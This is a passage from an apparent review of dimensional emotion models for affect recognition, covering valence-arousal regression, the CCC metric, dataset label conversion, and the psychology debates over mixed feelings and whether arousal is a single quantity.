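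This advantage depends on the psychological assumption that a point halfway between two emotional states represents a state halfway between them. The assumption holds well for anger and irritation. It is less convincing for rage and delight, because the midpoint between them is a highly activated state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and few people who get good news in the middle of an argument would describe passing through such a state.

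Continuous output is also easy to smooth over time. *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026) describes a small network that takes its input from a large pretrained face model and averages its predictions over neighbouring frames. It reached a CCC of 0.510 for valence and 0.615 for arousal, compared with 0.24 and 0.20 for the baseline. The team attributed most of the practical gain to this smoothing and to a modest use of other signals. Smoothing requires only that a person's state rarely jumps from one frame to the next, and it also works on a classifier's probabilities.

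Many systems do not predict emotion moment to moment. Each speaking turn in MSP-Podcast gets one score per scale, and Busso and colleagues kept turns under 11 seconds because emotion can change during a longer turn.

### A common scale

Datasets with different lists of emotions can still use the same valence-arousal plane, and their rating scales are easy to convert. Subtracting 4 and dividing by 3 converts a rating from a scale of 1 to 7 to one of −1 to 1, so the airline passenger's 2.1 for valence and 5.9 for arousal become −0.63 and 0.63.

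The arithmetic always works, but it cannot turn a rating of felt emotion from DEAP into a rating of perceived emotion like those in Aff-Wild2, or reconcile different definitions of arousal. Even results on a single dataset can be hard to compare. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review of methods, lists published scores on Aff-Wild2 without ranking them because they come from different editions of the competition, which used different numbers of videos and split them differently.

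Bergeron, Dhossou and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State*, tested how well the valence-arousal plane works as a common space for datasets with different kinds of labels. They wanted to help museum curators predict what visitors would feel when looking at an artwork, so their labels describe viewers' feelings. They used three sets of images: ArtEmis (paintings, with emotion labels and written explanations), D-ViSA (abstract art, with valence and arousal ratings) and EmoSet (photographs, with one emotion label each). They converted each emotion label to a point on the plane using a dictionary of coordinates for 20,000 English words.

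Training on all three sets together lowered the best score on each. The best accuracy fell from 71.1% to 60.2% on EmoSet and from 39.7% to 38.9% on ArtEmis, and the best correlation for valence on D-ViSA fell from 0.50 to 0.43. But the networks trained on all three avoided the worst failures of those trained on one set. For example, no network trained only on ArtEmis classified more than 22.6% of EmoSet correctly.

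The common scale makes it possible to pool data, but it relies on the psychological assumption that each emotion word has a single position. The dictionary gives "fear" the same coordinates whether the viewer is looking at a painting of a shipwreck or a photograph of a spider.

### Rare emotions

Some emotions are scarce in natural recordings. MSP-Podcast has 79,117 turns labelled neutral and 58,684 labelled happy, but only 1,943 labelled fear, which is 0.7% of the corpus. Only 794 of the fear turns are in the training portion. Fear is this rare even though Busso and colleagues used more than 48 criteria, based on existing recognition models, to find emotional turns to annotate. Their best baseline classifier had an F1 of 0.394 when every turn counted equally and 0.297 when every category did. The second score is lower because the classifier did poorly on the rare categories.

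Numerical targets shift the shortage of training examples from certain categories to extreme scores. Every turn has a valence and an arousal score and so helps to train both outputs, but the ratings cluster in the middle. Valence ratings form a single hump around 4, the neutral point, so turns with extreme scores are rare. A network trained on few turns with a valence of 1.5 will learn little about them, just as a classifier learns little about fear from a few examples.

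*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) describes the system that won the dimensional task of the Interspeech competition. Its builders treated the shortage as a problem for numerical prediction too, so they balanced the emotion categories in the training data to improve the numerical predictions. They could do this only because MSP-Podcast has both categorical and numerical labels.

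### Regression and the CCC

Predicting valence and arousal is a standard regression problem, so the network needs only two outputs and a measure of error. The error also reflects how far off a prediction is. Calling an angry voice frightened produces a small error, while calling it serene produces a large one. Standard classifier training treats both mistakes as equally wrong. Grading errors by distance is useful only if distances on the valence-arousal plane match the differences that matter. For a crisis line that needs to separate fear from anger, confusing the two is a serious mistake even though it produces only a small error.

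Squared error has a side effect that the CCC was brought in to correct. A network that is unsure does best, on average, by guessing near the middle, so its predictions vary less than the labels do. Suppose that the labels have a standard deviation of 0.3, that the predictions have one of 0.1, that the means are equal and that the correlation is 0.8. The formula from the first section becomes

CCC = (2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3² + 0.1² + 0²) = 0.048 / 0.10 = 0.48

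The predictions put the clips in nearly the right order, and still get little more than half of the 0.8 that the correlation would suggest. Stretching them raises the score without adding any information:

| Spread of predictions | Correlation | CCC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.052 |
| 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.032 |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.036 |

Squared error is lowest when the spread of the predictions equals the correlation times the spread of the labels, which is 0.24 here. The CCC is highest when the two spreads match. A network trained for CCC will therefore make more widely spread predictions than one trained for squared error, and its average error will be slightly larger.

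A wider spread of predictions matters for an alarm like the airline's. Suppose the alarm goes off when valence falls below −0.3, and the labels are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 16% of the labels would be low enough to trigger it. If the predictions were also normally distributed around zero, but with a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 0.1% of them would be.

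Most teams now train directly on the measure used to evaluate them. *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (2026) reports using a training objective based on the CCC, and in some experiments adding a term for average absolute error to keep training stable. ABAW ranks entrants by the mean of their CCCs for valence and arousal. SemEval instead uses root mean square error, which adds the squared errors on both axes for each text, averages these sums over all the texts and takes the square root. The choice of measure affects what counts as a good result. If the labels on a nine-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 on each axis, a system that returns the average label for every text has an error of about 1.4 points, which may look respectable, but a CCC of zero.

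A weakness of the CCC is that it depends on how varied the test clips are. If a set contains mostly neutral speech, errors of the same size produce a lower score. Busso and colleagues built one test set without searching for emotional speech, and 45.8% of its turns were neutral. Their best baseline for valence dropped from 0.722 on the main test set to 0.549 on this one. Some of the drop may have other causes, since raters also agreed less about the neutral speech. The lower figure is probably the better guide to performance on ordinary conversation.

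### The plane without the circle

This training procedure does not require emotions to lie on a circle. A network with two outputs would learn in the same way if they lay on a square, along a cross or in two clumps. It would also learn in the same way if the order of feelings around Russell's circle were wrong, because neither the CCC nor the squared error includes that order. *Developing a High-performance Framework* even swaps the two definitions, with arousal running from negative to positive and valence from calm to active. This mistake does not affect results in the competition, because the network is trained only on columns of numbers.

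The labels are usually no longer confined to a circle either. In FEELTRACE, the rim of the circle was the limit of emotional intensity, and the pointer could not go beyond it. Today's datasets usually let each scale run to its end separately, so the space is a square. For example, SemEval's scores for "amazing food", 8.50 and 8.25, become 0.875 and 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. That point is 1.19 from the centre, outside a circle of radius 1.

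*Distance-aware Soft Prompt Guidance for Multimodal Valence-Arousal Estimation* (2026) cites Russell's model as the basis of the task and notes that most systems treat the task as purely numerical regression. One exception is a 2021 system for images that Bergeron and colleagues describe. Its designers arranged eight emotions in a circle and penalised the network's mistakes according to the emotions' positions on it.

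Evidence for or against a circular order therefore matters little for these systems, which rely on the weaker claim that two numbers summarize emotion well. Papers usually cite Russell's paper for both claims without separating them.

### High, low and quadrants

Many researchers collect ratings on a fine scale and then split them into two classes, as the first AVEC did. This turns prediction into a classification problem with a score that is easy to understand. Splitting both valence and arousal gives four quadrants, and one dataset in Schneider and colleagues' review, CLAS, has only quadrant labels.

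Splitting ratings into high and low classes distorts them most near the cut. On a scale from 1 to 9 with a cut at 5, ratings of 4.9 and 5.1 end up in opposite classes, while 5.1 and 9 end up in the same one. Since ratings of natural speech cluster around the centre, many clips lie close to the cut, where small disagreements between raters can flip the label. Suppose two groups of raters score the same clips, their average scores correlate at 0.8, and the scores are normally distributed around the cut. The groups will then put about one clip in five in different classes. If valence and arousal are independent and the correlation is 0.8 on each, the groups will put more than a third of the clips in different quadrants.

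Quadrant labels also leave out neutral states and the differences between emotions in the same quadrant, so a bored passenger and a despairing one get the same label. Observers using FEELTRACE distinguished emotional clips from neutral ones very reliably, and in three of the four quadrants they also reliably distinguished between the two emotional clips that the researchers had chosen.

Researchers then tend to name the quadrants after emotions, which creates a new problem. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (Schreiber, Cinar and colleagues, 2025) calls the four quadrants sad, relaxed, angry and happy, and places stress in the angry quadrant, where arousal is high and valence is low. A smartwatch built on these labels would label someone worried about an exam as angry. Such a system has the main weakness of a category system, a short fixed list, but it can't separate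 fear from anger as a category system normally can.

### Training on numbers, categories or both

Bergeron and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They gave the same pretrained image network three kinds of output: probabilities for eight emotions, a single point on the plane, and a probability for each cell of a 28-by-28 grid over the plane. The grid can mark two distant areas at once, so it can represent a painting that delights some viewers and disgusts others. The researchers then converted each kind of output into the form the test required. They turned a point into emotion probabilities according to its distance from each emotion, and turned probabilities into a point by averaging the positions of the emotions.

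| Output of the network | EmoSet accuracy | ArtEmis accuracy | D-ViSA valence correlation | D-ViSA arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories | 71.1% | 39.7% | 0.445 | 0.139 |
| One point | 60.0% | 29.4% | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Grid over the plane | 50.5% | 39.8% | 0.450 | 0.081 |

For valence and for emotion labels, a network generally did best when its output matched the labels in the test. Predicting a valence-arousal point and converting it to a category lost more than 10 percentage points on both sets with emotion labels, while predicting eight categories and converting them to valence lost only 0.056 in correlation. The category network did best on arousal, although none of the three networks predicted it well. For these images, converting points to categories lost more information than converting categories to points. Part of the loss in converting points to categories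 may come from the conversion rule, which picks an emotion from distances alone.

The grid did better on images from datasets the networks had not seen. On a set of artworks with 20 possible emotions, after training on all three datasets, it chose the right emotion 10.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the categories and 7.6% for the point. These scores are low, but they suggest that the valence-arousal plane can help identify emotions missing from the training list, provided that the output is more than a single point.

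A system that predicts emotion categories well may not predict valence and arousal well, and vice versa. *Lessons Learnt* (2025) compares systems on data from the Interspeech competition. Its system combining speech and text had a higher F1 than the baseline (0.551 against 0.475, with every clip counting equally) but a lower average CCC for valence, arousal and dominance (0.581 against 0.642). The builders of the two systems had also adapted the speech model differently, so the choice of target may not be the cause of these differences.

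Training on both emotion categories and numerical ratings is common, but its benefit is harder to measure. Busso and colleagues first adapted their speech networks to predict valence, arousal and dominance, then trained them on these ratings and the emotion categories together. Finally, they froze the shared network and trained a separate output for each rating. They did not compare this with training without the categories, so their results cannot show how much the categories helped. Competition organisers are also starting to combine these targets. The eleventh ABAW has a single challenge that covers valence and arousal, expression categories and facial muscle movements.

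The best argument for using both emotion categories and valence-arousal ratings comes from the labels. When Busso and colleagues plotted every speaking turn in MSP-Podcast on the valence-arousal plane, the emotions lay in the expected quadrants, but the turns for each emotion were widely scattered. The average positions of contempt and disgust were so close that their names overlapped on the plot.

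## Whether pleasant and unpleasant are opposites

A parent at a child's wedding can feel both proud of the child and sad to lose them, which is hard to explain if pleasant and unpleasant are opposite ends of one scale. Psychologists have argued over such cases for decades, partly because "valence" has several meanings. Bosch, Fanfarillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sense-Making phase transition framework for Affect* that researchers use the word for felt pleasantness, for the positive or negative character of an emotion, for the tendency to approach or withdraw, and for a property of whatever a person is reacting to.

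### Feeling, judgement and pull

How someone feels, how good they judge an object to be, and whether it attracts or repels them usually go together. A person who enjoys a song thinks it is good and plays it again. But the three can come apart:

| Case | How it feels | How the person judges the object | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan watching a horror film | Frightening, perhaps also thrilling | The film is good, the monster is bad | Towards the film |
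| Someone looking at photographs of a childhood home | Warm, with an ache | The home was good, losing it was bad | Towards the photographs |
| Someone who envies a friend's prize | Unpleasant | The prize is good | Towards the prize |
| The airline passenger on hold | Unpleasant | The airline is bad | Stays on the line |

Enjoyed fear seems to mix pleasure and displeasure, but it counts against a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant only if the viewer feels pleasure during the frightening scene. A horror fan's ticket and good review don't prove this, because a person can feel only dread in the cinema, feel pleasure afterwards as relief, and still judge the film excellent and go to see the sequel.

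Pleasant nostalgia is harder to place on a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, because the warmth and the ache seem to belong to the same feeling about the same memory. A defender of the single scale can say that the feeling is mildly pleasant overall and that the person also judges the loss to be sad, or that the warmth and the ache alternate. Both descriptions are possible, and introspection doesn't easily settle which is right.

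Valence ratings describe feelings in DEAP but judgements in SemEval. Nearly everyone agrees that judgements can be mixed, since a dish can be delicious but too salty. A single scale from unpleasant to pleasant is therefore harder to defend for reviews than for moods.

### One scale or two channels

Russell holds that a person has one core affect at a time, with a single valence. His 1980 circle implied that opposites such as happy and sad should correlate at −1. In 1999 Russell and J. M. Carroll replaced this prediction with mutual exclusion, so "when you are happy, you are not sad", and any degree of sadness rules out happiness.

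Mutual exclusion produces a much weaker correlation than −1, because everyone who is sad, whether slightly or desperately, has the same happiness score of zero. Suppose that valence V is normally distributed around a neutral point of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Happiness equals V when V is positive and 0 otherwise, and sadness equals −V when V is negative and 0 otherwise. Each then has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. One of them is always zero, so their product is zero and their covariance is −(0.40)² = −0.16. This gives

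correlation = −0.16 / 0.34 = −0.47

If people rate each word from "not at all" upwards, ratings of "happy" and "sad" would have a correlation of about −0.5 if the two were exact opposites on a single scale.

People often read a scale meant to measure only happiness as running from sad to happy. Carroll and Russell gave participants a 7-point scale with "not happy" at one end and "happy" at the other, and asked them to label the five points in between. Every participant put a negative word, such as "sad", on the lowest of these points, and most placed neutral near the middle. Someone in a neutral mood might therefore tick the middle of both the "happy" scale and the "sad" scale, and a researcher would record them as moderately happy and moderately sad. Carroll and Russell instead asked first whether the person felt happy, yes or no, and asked how happy only if they said yes. With this format,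 only 11% of participants reported being both happy and sad.

John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed the main alternative, the evaluative space model, in 1994. It has two partly separate channels: positivity, which responds to things worth approaching, and negativity, which responds to threats. Both affect the valence a person experiences. Often one channel rises as the other falls, but one can also change alone, and both can rise or fall together. Cacioppo and Berntson expected high activity in both channels to be unpleasant and short-lived, because an animal has to either approach or flee. Their model therefore also predicts that people will usually feel either good or bad.

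Some of the evidence for two channels comes from animals. Rats given a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine alternated rapidly between the facial reactions for liking and disgust. Rats in a runway that led to both food and an electric shock went back and forth before committing to a direction. These results are good evidence that the two reactions have separate causes, but weaker evidence that an animal feels both at once, because a single scale would also produce alternation if the animal's state kept switching.

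The weak correlation between Watson and Tellegen's Positive Affect and Negative Affect does not support the two-channel view either. *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains that those rotated axes describe excitement and distress. Russell accepted that attitudes to an object can be good and bad at once, but he and the defenders of two channels disagree about whether a person's own state can be both.

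### Leaving the cinema and leaving college

In *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) used Carroll and Russell's own yes/no format in situations where mixed feelings seemed likely. They surveyed people entering or leaving an Ohio cinema showing *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy about a father who hides the truth from his son in a concentration camp. They also surveyed first-year students handing in their dormitory keys and new graduates handing in their gowns, and compared them with students on ordinary days. In each setting, the two groups consisted of different people.

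| Setting | People surveyed | Happy and sad, comparison group | Happy and sad, bittersweet group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Life Is Beautiful* | 177 | 10% (before the film) | 44% (after the film) |
| Moving out of the dormitory | 192 | 16% | 54% |
| Graduation | 115 | 20% | 50% |

Careless answering or a tendency to say yes to everything does not seem to explain the film result. Either should also have made people coming out of the moving film tick other opposites together more often, but there was no significant increase. The share ticking both calm and tense went from 9% to 12%, and the share ticking both excited and depressed went from 4% to 7%. The same check gave the same result for the two groups of students.

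The words "pleased" and "displeased" fit less well. They are close to "happy" and "sad" on the circle, but the share of people who felt both was only 6% before the film and 8% after it. If the film had activated a general channel for pleasure and another for displeasure, this share should have risen more. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people may not use "displeased" for their moods, or may have used the two words to judge the film. The researchers dropped the pair from the later surveys.

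New graduates rated themselves as more "bittersweet" than students did on an ordinary day, but students moving out of their dormitory did not. Some of the students moving out may not have known the word. When the researchers later asked for definitions, 24% of first-year students at their university got it wrong, compared with 7% of seniors at the graduates' university.

About half of the people in each bittersweet group did not report both feelings, so mixed feelings are common in such situations but far from universal.

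### Following feelings moment by moment

A questionnaire completed after the film, even one that asks about "right now", may pick up feelings from the previous two hours. In later studies, Larsen, McGraw and other colleagues therefore gave people two buttons, one to hold down while they felt happy and one while they felt sad, and asked them to hold down both when they felt both. In 2011 Larsen and McGraw showed clips from *Life Is Beautiful*, and viewers held both buttons down for longer than viewers of a comparison clip did.

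However, mixed feelings were rarer than in the questionnaires. In two of the 2011 studies, most people reported no mixed feelings during a clip that lasted nearly 20 minutes. In three others, 84% of people did not report feeling both at once after the clips. The argument for two channels rests on the reliable difference between bittersweet and ordinary clips, and on a minority of viewers.

In a 2007 study of enjoyed fear by Eduardo Andrade and Joel Cohen, people watched four and a half minutes of a horror film and rated themselves on a grid with one axis for happy, joyful and glad and another for afraid, scared and alarmed. People who disliked horror films reported plenty of fear and almost no happiness, as a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant predicts. Fans also reported considerable fear, but more happiness at the same time.

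These studies all used situations likely to produce mixed feelings. *Mixed Emotions* (2017) instead examined randomly chosen moments of people's inner experience. Most of these moments contained no feeling, and most of those that did contained only one. Sometimes several emotions blended into one experience, and occasionally a person had several distinct feelings at once. A single number therefore seems to misdescribe everyday moods in only a small share of moments.

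### How far Russell's replies succeed

Russell's point about answer formats is a good objection to older studies, in which an apparent mixture could mean only that people had read "not happy" as "sad". But it does not apply to the study by Larsen and colleagues, which used the format that he and Carroll had recommended and still found that about half of the graduates were both happy and sad.

His second reply is that a person's state could switch quickly between good and bad, as a drawing of a wire cube seems to flip between two orientations, and a slow measure would record both. Russell thought that the button studies reduce this problem but do not remove it. In one of them, the comparison clip had a happy part followed by a sad part, which gave viewers perhaps one occasion to switch, whereas *Life Is Beautiful* gave them many. Each switch could produce a short overlap on the buttons. In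 another study, which used a measure more sensitive to time, people reported more mixtures over longer periods. Switching is therefore still a plausible explanation for the film clips, but people would have to switch a great deal for it to explain why half of a graduating class said yes to both words.

The third reply separates a feeling from what it is about. A film can have funny parts and terrible parts, and viewers can judge it to be both while their core affect has one value. People may also notice that their state resembles two emotions, as when a person on a roller coaster recognises both excitement and fear. This explains studies that asked people how they felt about the outcome of a gamble, since that question invites a judgement. It explains the horror fans less easily, because the clips contained nothing happy to judge. Russell suggested that by "glad" the fans may have meant they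 were glad to be watching the kind of film they like.

The results for pleased and displeased give Russell some support, because viewers did not report both at once. But Larsen and colleagues suspect that viewers used those words to judge the film. If so, their judgements were unmixed, and Russell needs mixed judgements to explain why viewers reported being both happy and sad. A fair test would need a measure of core affect alone, which questionnaires made of emotion words do not provide. Russell concluded that both sides were still viable. Larsen (2017), in *Holes in the Case for Mixed Emotions*, thought the debate might never be settled, partly because the rival hypotheses may not be entirely falsifiable.

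The second and third replies can defend Russell's theory, but they do little to help engineers who use valence as a target. If a speaker in MSP-Podcast switches between delight and grief four times in one turn, or feels one thing but says that the news is both wonderful and awful, the turn's single valence label misses the mixture, just as it would if the speaker felt both emotions at once.

### What one number hides

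Suppose raters score a scene for pleasantness and unpleasantness separately, each from 0 to 4. Subtracting the second rating from the first gives an ordinary valence score. A scene rated 4 and 4, such as the wedding, gets 0, and so does a scene rated 0 and 0, such as an empty car park. Attitude researchers had the same problem and proposed measures of ambivalence. K. J. Kaplan's measure, from 1972, is the smaller of the two ratings. The psychologist Dale Griffin's is (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, where P and N are the two ratings.

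| Pleasant | Unpleasant | Valence (P − N) | Smaller rating | Griffin's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Griffin's index separates the wedding from the car park, but it gives the car park the same score as a mostly pleasant scene rated 3 for pleasant and 1 for unpleasant. Any single number will give the same score to some scenes that differ, so a system that needs to tell neutral from mixed has to keep two numbers.

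The problem affects the International Affective Picture System, a standard set of photographs that psychologists choose from using published valence ratings, which run from negative to positive. Koole (2016), in *Let's not be indifferent about neutrality*, showed that pictures with neutral ratings differ in how ambivalent they make people feel. The more ambivalent people felt about a picture, the more arousal they reported.

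The arousal score might recover some of the information that valence loses. Strong feelings of either kind tend to come with more arousal, so a mixed scene should often score near the middle for valence but high for arousal, while the car park is low on both. However, a clip of surprise can get similar scores, and a quiet mixture such as nostalgia may have low arousal.

Uncertain predictions and averages of conflicting ratings also fall in the middle of the scale. A valence output of 0 can therefore mean a calm speaker, a speaker with mixed feelings, disagreement among raters or an uncertain model. The supervisor at the airline would want to treat these cases differently.

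Bosch and colleagues propose a theory that keeps a single valence axis and still allows mixtures. They describe a person's evaluation of a sensation with a curve over the axis, in which each dip is a stable state. The position of a dip is its valence, and its depth is its arousal. In the simplest case the curve is

F(φ) = (a/2)φ² + (b/4)φ⁴

where φ is valence, and a and b set the shape. With a = 1 and b = 1, the only dip is at 0 and has no depth, which is a neutral state. With a = −1 and b = 1, there are dips at −1 and +1, each with a depth of 0.25, and the average of the two positions is again 0. In their model, the deeper of two unequal dips is the dominant state, and the shallower one is secondary. This is a formal proposal rather than an experimental result. It also seems closer to Russell's switching than to two feelings at once, since the curve gives the relative probability of each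 evaluation.

### Mixed labels in text

Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, measured the error introduced by forcing texts that express mixed feelings onto one scale. Researchers who combine emotion datasets often convert each label to a polarity, so that joy becomes positive and sadness negative. Öhman and Mohammad tested this conversion on English, Arabic and Spanish tweets that annotators had labeled separately for emotion and valence. It worked well for most tweets. Among tweets rated clearly positive or clearly negative, a simple lookup table covered 94.3% and was wrong on 3.5% of those it covered.

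The errors were concentrated in tweets with both pleasant and unpleasant labels, such as joy and anger. These tweets made up 9.0% of the clearly positive or negative ones but 54.8% of the errors made by a method that averaged the typical polarity of each label. The method got 33.6% of these tweets wrong, compared with 2.7% of the rest. Tweets with both kinds of label were also more than twice as likely as others to be rated "neutral or mixed" (38.2% against 16.4%). Like a valence of 0, that category doesn't distinguish neutral tweets from mixed ones.

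A tweet's opposed labels could come from different annotators. GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels, avoids this problem because its raw files keep each annotator's answers separate. Among judgements with more than one emotion, 16.28% combined a positive emotion with a negative one, compared with the 39.53% expected if annotators had combined labels at random. Positive and negative emotions therefore tend to exclude each other, as the single scale implies, but annotators sometimes report both. Mixtures were more common in longer comments, perhaps because they describe several events, but the rate was still 15.14% for single-sentence comments.

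Some apparent mixtures are uncertainty about meaning. Öhman and Mohammad had students judge 50 English words alone and then in sentences, choosing positive, negative, both or neither. The students chose "both" in 23.2% of judgements of words alone, but in only 8.9% of judgements of words in sentences. Students who had called a word "both" kept that answer in a sentence only 13.9% of the time, and otherwise mostly chose positive or negative, in nearly equal numbers. The researchers had picked words that were sensitive to context, so these percentages do not describe English in general, but they suggest that a rater who sees a very short extract may record ambivalence that the full conversation would remove.

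### What systems gain from keeping both

Öhman and Mohammad recommend keeping a class for mixed texts or letting the system decline to answer. Declining helped somewhat. One version answered for 91.4% of the clearly positive or negative tweets and was wrong on 2.8% of those, compared with 5.5% for a method that always answered. It did this largely by avoiding difficult cases, answering for only 15.4% of all tweets with opposed labels. Adding a neutral-or-mixed class to the averaging method only reduced errors across all tweets from 23.5% to 23.0%. These methods used only the emotion labels, and a model that also reads the text might do better.

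Other researchers drop the single scale and predict several emotions at once. *Memory-guided Prototypical Co-occurrence Learning for Mixed Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes systems that mark which emotions are present and systems that estimate how strong each one is. The grid that Bergeron and colleagues tried on artworks is another option, but it can't show whether one viewer has mixed feelings or two viewers disagree.

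The largest effort to label ambivalence directly is the Behavioral Ambivalence/Hesitancy corpus, which has 1,427 videos of 300 people in Canada and is the basis of a challenge at the eleventh ABAW. It was built for digital programmes that help people change their habits, whose users may both want to follow a suggestion and resist it. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (Martins, Pisaia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes Kaplan's measure and Griffin's index from separate positive and negative scores for each transcript. The scores are kept separate because subtracting one from the other would give neutral and ambivalent answers the same value.

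These scores belong to a set of 74 hand-designed features, which also cover pauses, pitch and hedging phrases. Adding them all to a network that already used audio and text raised average precision, a measure of how well the system ranks ambivalent videos above the rest, from 0.835 to 0.857. The F1, averaged over the two classes, rose only from 0.705 to 0.710. Adding only the text features raised average precision to 0.842 but lowered the F1 to 0.698. Martins and colleagues did not test the separate scores against a single net score, so the gain from keeping them separate is unknown, though it can't be large. Their final system came third in the challenge with an F1 of 0.7455, and the winner scored 0.7959.

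The corpus is also weak evidence about mixed feelings. Its label combines ambivalence with hesitancy, so it may include people who pause because they are unsure of a fact. The ambivalence is mainly about a proposed action, and Russell accepts that judgements and inclinations can conflict.

Separate scales for pleasantness and unpleasantness have a practical advantage because researchers can subtract one rating from the other to get ordinary valence, but they can't recover the two ratings from a single valence score. However, if raters take the bottom of the pleasantness scale to mean "unpleasant", the two scales will collect the same information twice. Asking Carroll and Russell's yes/no question before each scale is an easy way to prevent this.

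## Whether arousal is one quantity

The case for valence and arousal assumes that arousal is a single quantity and that people can judge it separately from valence. Either assumption could fail on its own. Tense energy and lively energy might be two different quantities that a single rating combines. Or arousal might be one quantity, but so closely tied to the strength of pleasant and unpleasant feelings that a separate rating adds little.

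### Four meanings of arousal

Besides felt activation and bodily arousal, the word "arousal" can mean alertness (how awake and attentive someone is) or the intensity of a feeling of any kind. Bosch and colleagues give a similar list and warn that models may use the same word for partly different phenomena. All four rise when a large dog charges at someone, but other situations pull them apart:

| Case | Felt activation | Bodily arousal | Alertness | Intensity of feeling |
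|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in deep grief | Low | Varies | Low | High |
| A nurse after a double shift, worried about a patient | Tense but worn out | Raised | Falling | Moderate |
| A trained free diver on a long descent | Calm | Low, as the heart slows | High | Low |
| Someone who has just run for a bus | High | High | High | Little or none |

An older tradition put most of this on one scale. *The Implications of Arousal Effects for the Study of Affect and Memory* quotes a 1962 definition by the psychologist Elizabeth Duffy, in which arousal runs from sleep to extreme effort or intense excitement. The diver is hard to place on that scale because she is wide awake but neither excited nor straining.

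Standard rating instructions have the same problem. *How Are You Feeling?* (Kron, Goldstein and colleagues, 2013) used the usual wording for rating emotional pictures. At one end of the arousal scale people feel "stimulated, excited, frenzied, jittery, wide-awake, or aroused", and at the other they feel relaxed, calm, sluggish, dull, sleepy or bored. The diver is wide awake and calm, and the nurse is jittery and sleepy, so each belongs at both ends and would probably mark the middle.

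### Thayer's energy and tension

The psychologist Robert Thayer thought that describing people like the nurse required two scales. In *Toward a Psychological Theory of Multidimensional Activation (Arousal)* (1978), he separated energetic arousal, which runs from tired to lively, from tense arousal, which runs from calm to tense. Energetic arousal follows the daily cycle of sleep and waking and responds most to physical exercise. Tense arousal underlies anxiety and reactions to stress such as loud noise, and meditation lowers it.

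Thayer's evidence came mainly from a checklist of adjectives such as "peppy", "drowsy", "jittery" and "placid", on which people rated how they felt at that moment. Factor analysis gave four groups of words: energy, tiredness, tension and calm. In two large studies, energy and tiredness correlated at −0.58 and −0.49, and tension and calm at −0.50 and −0.41. Thayer was cautious about treating each pair as opposite ends of one scale, because the correlations were well short of −1. But this gave little reason for caution, since even exact opposites, such as happy and sad, can correlate at only about −0.5.

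He also described cases in which tension and energy moved in opposite directions. In an experiment that induced three levels of anxiety, the most anxious group was the most tense, but also tired and low in energy. Eight women recorded their states on depressed days and on comparison days, and on the depressed days they were always tense, tired and short of energy. The sample was small, but most readers will have felt tense and tired at the same time.

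*The Implications of Arousal Effects* describes moderate arousal as feeling lively and extreme arousal as feeling tense. If so, a single scale could explain why very anxious people lose their liveliness, but not why they feel tired.

A better reply uses Russell's plane. If its axes are rotated by 45 degrees, Thayer's energy corresponds to positive activation and his tension to negative activation. Suppose the nurse's tension is 2 points above neutral and her energy 2 points below. The rotation then gives an arousal of 0 and a valence of −2.8, so the plane represents her as miserable. But the plane allows no other valence for those scores, so representing a nurse who is equally tense and tired but pleased with her night's work would require a third axis.

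The rotation therefore predicts that energy and tension together determine valence. If valence and arousal are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it also predicts that energy correlates with valence at 0.71 and tension at −0.71. Thayer described both links as weak. In 2002 Ulrich Schimmack and Rainer Reisenzein also argued that energy and tension are not mixtures of valence and activation. However, self-reports of current mood on Thayer's dimensions and on Russell's overlap heavily, though not perfectly. The rotation is probably a fair approximation for most moods and wrong for some.

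Physiological measurements don't settle whether arousal is one quantity. Thayer pointed out that heart rate, skin conductance and muscle tension rise both when someone mows a lawn and when they fear an electric shock.

### Six possible relations

The other half of the premise, that people can read arousal apart from valence, depends on how the two are related. Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, found six answers in the literature:

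| Relation | What it implies | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | How pleasant a state is says nothing about its arousal | Russell's 1980 model and many mood questionnaires |
| Rising line | Good feelings are excited, bad ones gloomy | A Western preference for excited pleasure |
| Falling line | Good feelings are calm, bad ones tense | Freud's view of pleasure as a release of tension |
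| Symmetric V | Arousal is lowest at neutral and rises equally in both directions | Theories that equate arousal with intensity |
| Asymmetric V | The same, with unequal arms | The two-channel model of Cacioppo and Berntson |
| Inverted V | States are most pleasant at medium arousal | The theory of optimal arousal |

A correlation near zero does not establish independence, because it only measures how well a straight line fits. Suppose five states have valences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and arousals of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The correlation is zero, yet valence determines arousal. The near-zero correlation across Russell's 28 words therefore did not rule out a V-shaped relation.

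Kuppens and colleagues instead fitted a set of curves to each dataset and chose the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. With both quantities measured from neutral, the main family of curves is

arousal = a + b × |valence| for unpleasant states

arousal = a + c × |valence| for pleasant states

If b and c are both zero, valence and arousal are independent. If b and c are equal and positive, the curve is a symmetric V, and if they are equal in size but opposite in sign, it is a straight line. Some versions also let the two arms start at different heights.

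### Eight datasets

| What people rated | People | Best-fitting relation | Variance in arousal explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 956 emotional pictures, averaged over raters | About 100 per picture | V, steeper for unpleasant | 34% |
| How they felt right now | 1,331 | V, steeper for pleasant | 6% |
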